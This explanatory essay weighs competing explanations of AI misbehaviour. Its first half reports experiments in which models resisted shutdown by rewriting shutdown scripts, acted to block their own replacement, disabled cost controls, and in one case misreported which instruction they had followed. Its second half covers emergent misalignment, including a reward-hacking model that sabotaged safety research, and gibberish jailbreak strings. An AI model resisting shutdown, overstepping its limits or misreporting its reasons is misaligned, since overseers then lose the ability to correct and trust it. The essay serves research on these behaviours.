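Explanations of what an agent is trying to do can also fit almost anything if we allow enough auxiliary assumptions. A much-discussed example is *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. Models were solving a series of simple maths problems on a computer when a message announced that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs, for example by rewriting the shutdown script.

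At least three explanations predict that a model would resist shutdown while solving problems. The model may have a drive to survive. It may instead have a drive to finish its task, perhaps because training rewarded it for solving problems despite obstacles. Or its instructions may not make clear whether accepting the shutdown or finishing the problems takes priority when it cannot do both.

Palisade changed the instructions to try to rule out the explanation that models were unsure which instruction took priority. When the prompt said "allow yourself to be shut down", Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet always complied, but three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown script in some runs. When the prompt added "even if you have not completed the task", OpenAI's codex-mini still resisted in 47% of runs.

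To test for a drive to survive, Palisade also warned the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Resistance rose substantially in every model tested. But the researchers thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional, and a dramatic warning may also prompt a model to play a machine that fears death.

Asking the models did not help much. They often replied that they had needed to finish the task, but one said it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been told to do the opposite.

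### Testing for unclear priority

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a test of the unclear-priority explanation in a similar environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to call a command to get each maths problem, then submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, it learned that the next call would shut down its machine. To comply, it had to make that call and lose the chance to submit.

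| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Statement that accepting shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

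The model complied only if it made the call at once. Anything else counted as a failure, including saving work, submitting answers early or reading the shutdown script. The 7% in the first row therefore does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, which may be why it found that Gemini always complied after a warning while DeepMind found 84%. The strict measure also makes the later results more impressive, because the model complied without investigating first.

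The last row is a control without a goal conflict: the maths is finished and the instructions no longer conflict. A strong drive to survive should still cause resistance here, but a drive to finish the task or unclear priority between instructions should not. Gemini complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 episodes each. This is evidence against a strong drive to survive, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations.

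If the episodes are independent, zero failures in 1,000 lets us exclude failure rates above about 0.3% at the 95% level. At a rate of 0.3%, the probability of seeing no failures would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. For the 500 episodes with o3 or o4-mini, the limit is about 0.6%.

A run of episodes without resistance is therefore much better evidence against a strong drive to survive than against a weak one. No resistance in 1,000 episodes would favour the hypothesis of no drive-caused resistance by about 23,000 to 1 over a drive that causes resistance in 1% of episodes despite clear instructions, but by only 2.7 to 1 over a drive that causes it in 0.1%. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival remains possible. These limits apply only to this environment and these prompts.

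Another limit of the test is that DeepMind told the model about its replacement only after making the priority clear, when compliance was already at 100%. Palisade's warning that the model would never run again did increase resistance, but it came with less explicit instructions. A weak preference for survival might affect behaviour only when the instructions leave the priority unclear. Adding the news of replacement to the version with 84% compliance would test this, since compliance could fall further.

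### What a clearer prompt changes

Clarifying a prompt can remove a behaviour for more than one reason. DeepMind's improved prompt said that shutdown came first, but it also told the model to keep calling the command. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes didn't call the command because it thought stopping was the way to accept shutdown, so some of the rise in compliance from 84% to 100% may have come from telling the model how to comply. Testing the two additions separately would show how much each contributed.

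Gemini may also have taken the shutdown message as part of the challenge. When it failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress, but in 89% of these failures it also mentioned that the message might be part of the challenge. A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that the warning was clear, since someone told to hand over their pen during a maths quiz would not hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because players expect obstacles to be part of the game. Stating plainly that the shutdown instruction takes priority over the task would remove this misunderstanding too.

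A reader of *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* favoured the explanation that the models act as if a hidden grader will score their work, as in their training. The reader rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule in which the model would earn points for the task until it learned of an imminent shutdown, and after that only for the shutdown. In 100 runs each with this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini avoided it once. With another 100 runs of o4-mini at a higher reasoning setting, the total was 1 in 400. Adding a line like Palisade's "never run again" warning raised it to 4 in 400, a difference that could easily be chance.

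This result fits a strong drive to finish tasks, because the scoring rule changes what counts as finishing. It also fits unclear priority between the instructions, because the rule specifies which one takes precedence. The reader had tuned the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the result for o3 is the fairest test. A better experiment would compare two prompts that people judge equally clear, only one of which mentions points. If models act for an imagined grader, the prompt with points should work better.

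In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya (2026) encountered the same difficulty with models that deliberately do badly on a test. They told DeepSeek R1 that it was being evaluated for deployment, and included a file stating that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, it would undergo "unlearning" instead of being deployed. R1 could score almost 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. This looks like self-preservation, but in its reasoning, R1 often interpreted the file as a sign that the user wanted a low score.

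The researchers therefore edited the prompt and the file. One version removed a confusing sentence, made the file longer and marked the section on consequences as something for models to ignore. The rate of low scores fell to 6.5%. A misunderstanding would explain the drop, but a model that wanted to avoid unlearning might also have scored higher if it obeyed the note. In another version, the consequences appeared in a log of old changes, with a message that the policies still applied, and the rate fell to 4.2%. This is better evidence against self-preservation, because a model that wanted to avoid unlearning still had a reason to score low.

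The same edits reduced o3's rate from 31.6% to zero. But one of the researchers said in the discussion under a companion post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, that they were less confident about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning. According to the post, changing the prompt is by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about a model's motives, but it can be hard to know what the change altered. Making one change at a time, and also testing a change of similar length that should have no effect, reduces this problem.

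### Resistance despite explicit instructions

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's later and much larger experiments, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to. Models were consistently less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. This is surprising, because OpenAI, for one, trains its models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's.

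Most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one model, Grok 4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports results for instructions in the user's message. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. With one, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of trials, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction said to accept shutdown even if this interrupted the task, but in only 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

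Thorstad concludes that the study supports only a limited claim about shutdown resistance, since it used one task and the problem occurred mostly in one of thirteen models. These are fair reasons to limit how far the finding is generalised, but they don't explain Grok 4's behaviour, and DeepMind's tests did not include that model.

DeepMind responded to an earlier version of Palisade's finding that clearer prompts had not eliminated resistance. It ran Palisade's prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts, at least by its strict measure. DeepMind took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to how people instruct them. Because both sets of prompts greatly increased compliance, it also saw the results as evidence against a strong and robust drive to survive.

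The second conclusion is stronger than the first. If we treat every failure as evidence that the instructions were still not clear enough, unclear priority can explain any result. The explanation is then parsimonious by components, since it has only one cause, but it rules out almost nothing, so it is not parsimonious by constraints. Palisade's most explicit prompt gave shutdown priority over everything else, and it is hard to see what remained unclear.

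We could test whether unclear priority explains the resistance by measuring clarity separately. People who have not seen the results could read each prompt and say which instruction should take priority. If they all agree on a prompt and a model still resists in 20% of episodes, unclear priority is probably not the whole explanation for that model. The prompt might still be unclear to the model for some other reason, but anyone who proposes such a reason should say what else it predicts.

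Clear instructions do not always stop other misbehaviour either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that, in experiments following a July 2026 security incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer even when explicitly told that the maintainer was real and that it should not attack them.

### Two ways of counting causes

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, two people used simplicity to reach opposing conclusions. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it sees that shutdown would prevent it from completing its task. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. Nanda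 argued that following instructions and the narrow kind explain all the results, and that adding the general kind seems like "needless complications".

The critic replied that the narrow reasoning was already worrying. A model that works out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its maths can work out the same for any other goal, without a separate drive to survive. On this account, models recognise that avoiding shutdown is useful but give more weight to explicit instructions to allow it. The critic thought this explained the data better than ambiguous instructions did.

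Nanda counts the causes needed to explain behaviour in one environment, while the critic counts those needed across all the situations in which an agent might do something useful but unwanted, such as avoiding shutdown, acquiring resources or escaping oversight. In Nanda's one environment, two causes are enough, and a general drive would be a third that adds no new predictions. Across all the situations, an explanation based on unclear instructions needs a separate ambiguity for each, whereas one pattern of reasoning covers them all. The critic's explanation fits Newton's preference for assigning the same causes to the same effects.

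Each argument is reasonable for the claim it addresses. Nanda shows that the maths environment gives little evidence of a general drive, which was the post's question. The critic's claim covers far more behaviour, but the maths environment tests very little of it. The critic was not proposing the drive that Nanda rejected, so they disagreed less about the mechanism than they seemed to.

Nanda and the critic mainly disagreed about how much control instructions give developers. Nanda thought that if developers could set a model's goal in each session, and tell it that certain limits took precedence, the worst problems would become fairly tractable. The critic expected each instruction to fix only the particular behaviour it addressed, so that an instruction to accept shutdown, for example, would not stop a model from reporting its user to the government.

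Someone then asked about a prompt containing only a general statement, such as that the model's real goal was to obey the user's intent, and guessed that it would not stop the resistance. Nanda agreed, but thought the reason would be that a model in such an odd situation would not know what the user intended. Both views predict that the statement will fail, so the experiment would not separate them.

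A better test would use several tasks, each with a different unwanted step that would help the model finish. The model could disable a shutdown script in one task, borrow a colleague's password in another and hide an error in a third. Every prompt would state the same general limit without naming any of these steps, and independent readers would confirm beforehand that the limit clearly forbids all three. The unwanted steps should become rare in every task if Nanda's hope is right, but continue until the prompt names them one by one if the critic is right.

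A commenter suggested another test: give a model its goal through fine-tuning instead of instructions. If the model resisted shutdown with no conflicting instruction in the prompt, unclear priority between instructions could not explain it. A DeepMind researcher replied that resistance would probably be stronger in that case. The result would show how widely the unclear-priority explanation applies, but it would not decide between Nanda's view and the critic's, since a model can reason about how to achieve a goal wherever the goal came from.

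### Varying one pressure at a time

Many tests of self-preservation change several things at once, such as the threat, the model's goal and the options it has left. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two well-known studies and finds that they cannot yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to an end from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger. In newer experiments, researchers try to separate these explanations by changing only one condition in the scenario.

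*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven technical tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to save a training run before a cost limit ended it, and could take a shortcut by disabling the cost controls. Each task had eight versions, which varied conditions such as whether the shortcut was forbidden, whether it was useful and whether the official procedure still worked. Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases.

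Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. With 210 runs per version, this amounts to 33 more runs with a shortcut, a large share of the 86. Neither emphasising that success was critical nor certain changes in framing had a comparable effect. This supports the view that models take forbidden steps mainly when their task requires them. However, both Nanda and the critic would have predicted this result.

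Another comparison in the design bears more directly on motives. The shortcut is allowed in two versions but helps with the task in only one. A model that takes it mainly because it helps should take it less often when it is useless, while a model drawn to more access or a longer life for their own sake should take it in both. Confusion about the rules should affect both versions equally, because the shortcut is allowed in each.

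*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found more resistance in a test where a simulated person gives the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement. Fifteen models acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are not comparable with those from *Instrumental Choices*, partly because *SurvAIval* also counts arguing and stalling.

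Zhang and colleagues lowered eight pressures one at a time. When they threatened to restrict the agent instead of deleting it, the agent blocked the outcome in 12% of episodes, down from 24%. This was the only change that reduced resistance in which agents cited their own fate, while four other changes reduced resistance in which they cited the task. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, but if the stated reasons were arbitrary, we would not expect the two kinds of resistance to respond to different pressures.

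Unclear priority alone explains these results less well than it explained DeepMind's. They suggest that what happens to the agent makes a difference in some settings, although a threat of deletion may also make a scenario more dramatic. *SurvAIval* addresses a related question with matched pairs of scenarios that involve the same decision and differ only in what it harms. An agent that cares especially about its own survival should resist more when the decision harms the agent itself than when it harms another useful tool, whereas an agent that protects whatever its work depends on should resist equally in both cases.

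### Morgan's canon

Psychologists who study animals have long faced the same choice between explanations. C. Lloyd Morgan argued against crediting animals with higher faculties than necessary to explain their behaviour, a rule now called Morgan's canon. His fox terrier Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony put his head through the railings in one place after another until he happened to lift the latch, and then get quicker at it with practice. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

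By Morgan's canon, the simpler explanation was preferable, but the evidence for that explanation came from his record of how the dog had learned. Morgan did not think a simpler explanation was necessarily true, and he allowed explanations in terms of higher faculties when there was independent evidence that the animal had them.

During ape language research in the 1970s, a chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned some sign language, signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some observers took this as a new name for the swan, but they lacked the evidence to rule out that she had signed first for the water and then for the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs repeated what a teacher had just signed. Imitation and language both predict signing after a teacher signs, so telling them apart requires cases where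 no teacher has prompted the animal.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares this episode with research on scheming, in which AI models are said to covertly pursue their own aims. It warns against attributing too many human traits to models, relying on anecdotes, and testing without a clear theory. Like the story of the swan, a transcript of a model disabling a shutdown script shows that the behaviour occurred, but several explanations predict it.

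Sober has criticised Morgan's canon for guarding against crediting an animal with a faculty it lacks, but not against denying it a faculty it has. Which mistake is worse depends on the consequences. For a developer deciding whether to give an agent control of a power station, wrongly concluding that the agent has no drive to avoid shutdown could be much worse than wrongly concluding that it has one. This is a reason to take precautions, but it is not evidence that the drive exists.

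It is also unclear how to apply the canon to language models, because there is no agreed scale of lower and higher faculties for them. A drive to finish tasks may seem lower than a drive to survive, since training rewards finished tasks directly. But confusion about priorities is not obviously lower than either, because a model confused in this way has to represent two instructions, notice that they conflict and try to work out which one the user cares about more. We therefore still need experiments to choose between these explanations.

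One well-documented episode, without a control condition, is enough to show that a model can sabotage its shutdown script, provided that nobody told it to. Showing that it did so in order to survive requires a control condition in which survival is no longer at stake but everything else is the same. Claims about how often it happens need a representative sample of situations, since researchers who try enough prompts can probably find one that produces almost any behaviour. Researchers who report such a behaviour should therefore also say how many prompts they tried before they found it.

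## Explaining many behaviours by one persona

The persona selection model explains many behaviours by one cause, the character that a chatbot plays. It would replace more separate explanations than any other current theory. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic set it out in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit the idea to earlier writers, including janus (2022), Shanahan and colleagues (2023) and nostalgebraist (2025).

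### Two claims and a prediction rule

A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a language model can simulate in text. The theory claims that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many personas, because predicting a novel or a forum argument requires predicting what the people in it will do. It also claims that post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, whose lines the network writes when it replies to a user. We can then predict a chatbot's behaviour largely from the Assistant's traits.

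These claims imply that training on a response to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

In the formal version in *the persona selection model*, pre-training gives each possible Assistant a probability, and each training example is evidence that changes these probabilities. Suppose there are only three possible characters, and the training example is a piece of code with a security flaw that the user did not ask for:

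| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding the flaw | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and helpful | 95% | 1% | 42% |
| Careless | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 22% |

The malicious character is still the least probable of the three, but its probability has risen from 1% to 22%. If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a lesson, all three characters might have supplied it 90% of the time, and their probabilities would not have changed. The theory therefore predicts that the same code can have different effects depending on the request.

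Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to treat training as exactly this kind of calculation. Under that calculation, ten independent examples would make the malicious character about 2,400 times as probable as the careless one, and thousands would make it almost certain. But models trained on thousands of such examples still answer most questions harmlessly, so the rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

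### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant gave insecure code without a warning. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the rate of misalignment was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a list of 48 fixed in advance.

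The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set caused broad misalignment, while the matching correct answers did not. They also produced the effect in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for inaccurate answers. A reward contains much less information than a written example, so they suggested that training might be drawing on something the network already represented.

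According to the persona selection model, cruelty and code sabotage go together because a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. It similarly explains why a language model trained to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by stating that the United States had 38 states.

The theory explained these results after the fact rather than predicting them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Marks and colleagues published their post roughly a year later. If training on insecure code had left the model well behaved elsewhere, someone could have said the theory predicted this too, since careless programmers who mean no harm write most insecure code.

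This objection has some force, but the theory concerns the change from the original model, and malice can become much more probable even if carelessness remains the more likely explanation. It is also hard to make the theory fit both possible results for the bird names, because few modern writers use them. The way to settle such disputes is to write down the prediction, and how probable we think each character is, before training the model.

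### When the user asks for the bad code

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user requested insecure code for educational purposes. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. This comparison is much better evidence for the theory than the original effect, because it rules out the explanation that insecure code alone is enough to cause the misalignment.

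Developers have turned the result into a method called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests the bad behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. That desire went away when the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating. The summary compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

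However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that some misalignment remained. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers again when they added cues from the training prompts to unrelated questions, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. In their experiments with inoculation prompts, even a system prompt with the opposite meaning could bring the misalignment back if its form was similar.

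The theory has trouble explaining this, because someone who supplies flawed code for a lesson has no reason to turn malicious when a user mentions education. Treating the Assistant as a range of possible characters, with the prompt helping to select one, doesn't explain why a harmless cue selects a malicious character. The narrower rule that misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the training prompts predicts these cases better.

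The more limited rule also fits two other experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. In one, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. In the other, they trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. When 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary conditions, but 25% of the time when they instructed it in the system prompt to format its answer as Python code.

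The theory of a malicious character can explain why the fishing answers are harmful in ways that go beyond poisoned recipes. The simpler rule, based on resemblance to the training prompts, cannot. The two explanations therefore work best together, with the rule used to predict when the misalignment appears and the theory to predict what form it takes.

The effect of the request may also depend on the model. Nadaf trained a much smaller open model, with 14 billion parameters, on both versions of the code. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the insecure version, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after the educational one, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. After the first step of training, misaligned answers were more probable with the insecure version for 69% of 75 groups of prompts, as the theory predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of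 the effect that the two versions shared.

### Personas inside the network

If fine-tuning selects a character that the network already represents, we should be able to find traces of that character in the network before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues looked for them using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on some of GPT-4o's pre-training text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers, strengthened each one in the original model, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

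One of the ten features, which they named "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad answers. The effects of these interventions are evidence of a mechanism, not only of a rule that fits.

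Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions, called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They got the vector for evil by comparing the network's activity under evil and kind system prompts. According to Marks and colleagues, activity shifts along the same vectors whether a prompt or further training changes the behaviour. We would expect this under the theory, which treats prompting and training as ways of selecting a character.

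Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the network's activity with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful professionals. Pushing the activity the other way made models respond as if they were not AI assistants, and emotional conversations could also cause some drift in that direction. The axis was already present in versions of the models that had only been pre-trained. This is good evidence that post-training did not create the Assistant from nothing, though it doesn't show how much post-training added.

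Later studies tested the theory's claim about where the persona comes from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in pre-training could still steer the finished assistant. We would not expect this if post-training built the character from scratch. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues strengthened single features in four aligned open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

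*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that pre-trained models represent emotions as well as their post-trained versions do. The paper counts this as direct support for the persona selection model, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because any network that predicts novels well probably has to represent emotions, whether or not its later behaviour comes from a character.

Nadaf ran the most direct test of whether a persona is necessary. He gave the small model identical replies after two system prompts, one describing a dangerously reckless speaker and the other a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he removed this part of the activity throughout training on bad data, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding the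 part he had identified to the untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

Removing the persona also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being taught, so the broad misalignment may have disappeared simply because the training no longer worked. To show that the persona connects the two, we would need an intervention that leaves the model giving bad advice on the trained subject but behaving well on others.

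Marks and colleagues warn of another bias. Features that a network reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it learns later. Researchers would then find the reused ones more often and overestimate how much of the behaviour those features explain.

### One villain or several

The toxic persona was only one of ten features that controlled misalignment, and many of the others related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas strengthening a satire feature did. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. None of these patterns of misbehaviour matched any single feature.

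Other researchers asked misaligned models to describe themselves. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of an open model on six kinds of bad data and asked each copy whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI:

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Harmful answers, taking the worst of ten |
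|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

If all six copies were playing the same villain, we would expect them to describe themselves the same way. If we add that some villains admit what they are and others lie, the theory fits any description a model gives, unless it also predicts which data produce which kind of villain. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some data strengthen the traits behind harmful answers without much affecting those behind self-description. In their preliminary analysis, the two sets of traits corresponded to nearly independent directions in the network's activity.

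The original statement of the theory allows for a range of possible Assistants, from which the prompt selects, and doesn't require one coherent character. This makes the theory compatible with all six copies, but also less informative. It still has one component, "the persona", but the number of possible personas grows, so the theory looks simpler when judged by its components than when judged by its constraints.

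In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single misalignment score leaves out. They trained eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and tested the 104 resulting models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The usual score, based on eight questions, predicted the overall amount of misbehaviour well but left 40.5% of the variation in the models' profiles unexplained. Among pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase.

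The two newest models hardly changed overall. The average increase was 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B, mostly from deception, and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have reached less of Qwen's unusual architecture. A supporter of the persona selection model could instead say that the newer models' post-training had made a good Assistant so probable that a few thousand bad examples could not outweigh it. Adding this explanation would be reasonable if it also led to a successful prediction, for example that more bad examples would eventually have the usual effect.

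Other explanations do not involve a new character. For example, training on bad data may damage the network's ability to keep characters distinct, so that the Assistant's lines get mixed with those of others. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test in which researchers train the network on harmful data while also training it to keep its other characters' answers to a questionnaire unchanged. If the Assistant still becomes harmful, a change of character can occur without this kind of damage.

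Small details of the data can matter too. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to make a misaligned GPT-4o behave well again. We would expect such a quick recovery if training only has to switch between characters the model already knows. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports an almost immediate recovery, and traces most of it to differences in the length of the training responses. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that weak datasets and too few causal interventions have led researchers in this field to read too much into models' behaviour.

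### Mistakes that no character would make

Chatbots also do things that seem unlike anything a person would do. They have miscounted the letter R in "strawberry" and stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the limits of the underlying network. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted a mistake or may not have known better, and neither would show that the author had stopped writing a character.

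A limit on the network's ability to count letters is an auxiliary assumption, and it is legitimate if we have evidence for the limit apart from the mistake it is meant to explain. We do, because a language model receives tokens rather than individual letters. The assumption also predicts that the network will miscount whichever character it plays. If it counted correctly as a schoolteacher and wrongly as the Assistant, the limit could not explain the mistake.

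The persona explanation is less convincing for self-contradiction. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the network holds two conflicting beliefs about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. The second belief restates the behaviour it is supposed to explain. We would need evidence of it in other behaviour, such as how the Assistant answers simple questions that really are tricks.

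Strings of near-gibberish are a third difficulty. Researchers can search for a string that makes a model comply with a harmful request, even though it would persuade no ordinary person. The reply is that the string exploits a fault in the network and makes the Assistant's answer begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here's", after which the most plausible continuation is for the character to go on helping. Writing a compliant opening into the Assistant's reply often works without any strange string, which independently supports the second step. Why the string produces the opening remains unexplained.

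Together, these assumptions could make the theory impossible to refute. If we attribute every human-like behaviour to the persona and every other behaviour to the network's limits, no output can count against the theory. To avoid this, we have to establish in advance what the network can do, preferably by testing it on text unrelated to the Assistant. A strange behaviour that persists when the network clearly could avoid it should then count against the theory.

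Marks and colleagues name one observation that would count against their theory: text in the Assistant's reply that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a coded message. Three other results could also count against it. An assistant might pursue the same unusual aim whichever character it played, even though no character in its training text had that aim. Removing the persona features might leave broad misalignment unchanged in a model that had still learned the bad behaviour. Training on requested bad code might cause as much misalignment in large models as training on unrequested bad code, as it did in Nadaf's small model.

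### Whether anything else has aims

Even if the Assistant is a character, it may not be the only thing with aims. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities and do not choose between them:

| View | What has aims |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters; the network runs them as a computer runs programs |
| Router | The characters, and perhaps a simple mechanism that switches between them |
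| Author | The characters, and a simulated author or storyline that decides what happens to them |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for alien purposes of its own |

The last view is named after a tentacled monster that people often draw wearing a friendly mask. If this view is right, knowing the Assistant's character is not enough to predict what a chatbot will do, because the network could stop playing that character.

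Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might learn a router that plays Alice most of the time and switches to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so with the router the user is misled even though no character has lied. Someone who checked the network for signs of a lying character would find them only if it had learned to play the dishonest Alice.

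In one experiment that bears on these views, Marks and colleagues wrote a message in a user's voice that set two tasks and said a coin flip would decide between them. The task for heads was to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks, and the task for tails was to write a program to poison a city's water, one of its least preferred. The message stopped just before the result, and the network continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

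The network was writing the user's words here, not the Assistant's. A model that only predicts a fair coin flip should give heads and tails about equal probability, and the pre-trained version of the same network typically did. The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides, which rules out a simple bias towards the word "heads". So something added in post-training affects text outside the Assistant's replies.

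It is less clear why the model favours outcomes the Assistant would prefer. On the shoggoth view, the network has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. On the author view, it has learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters. A more mundane possibility is that post-training made all text that leads towards serious harm less probable. This is consistent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changing the subject when it has to continue a document on making anthrax. Researchers could test this possibility with pairs of harmless tasks, one of which the Assistant likes better, since there would be no harm to avoid.

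Other evidence counts against the strongest shoggoth view. Without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file and continued the file. Post-trained models mostly behave like pre-trained ones in such settings, and show no sign of pursuing aims of their own. This is only weak evidence against hidden aims that appear in rare situations.

### Why training might reuse a character

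So far, we have preferred simple explanations. Marks and colleagues argue that training also tends to produce simple solutions. Once a network can simulate many characters, adapting one of them is a simpler way to produce good replies than building a new source of behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. If they are right, we have a reason to expect a simple explanation of an assistant's behaviour to be true as well as convenient.

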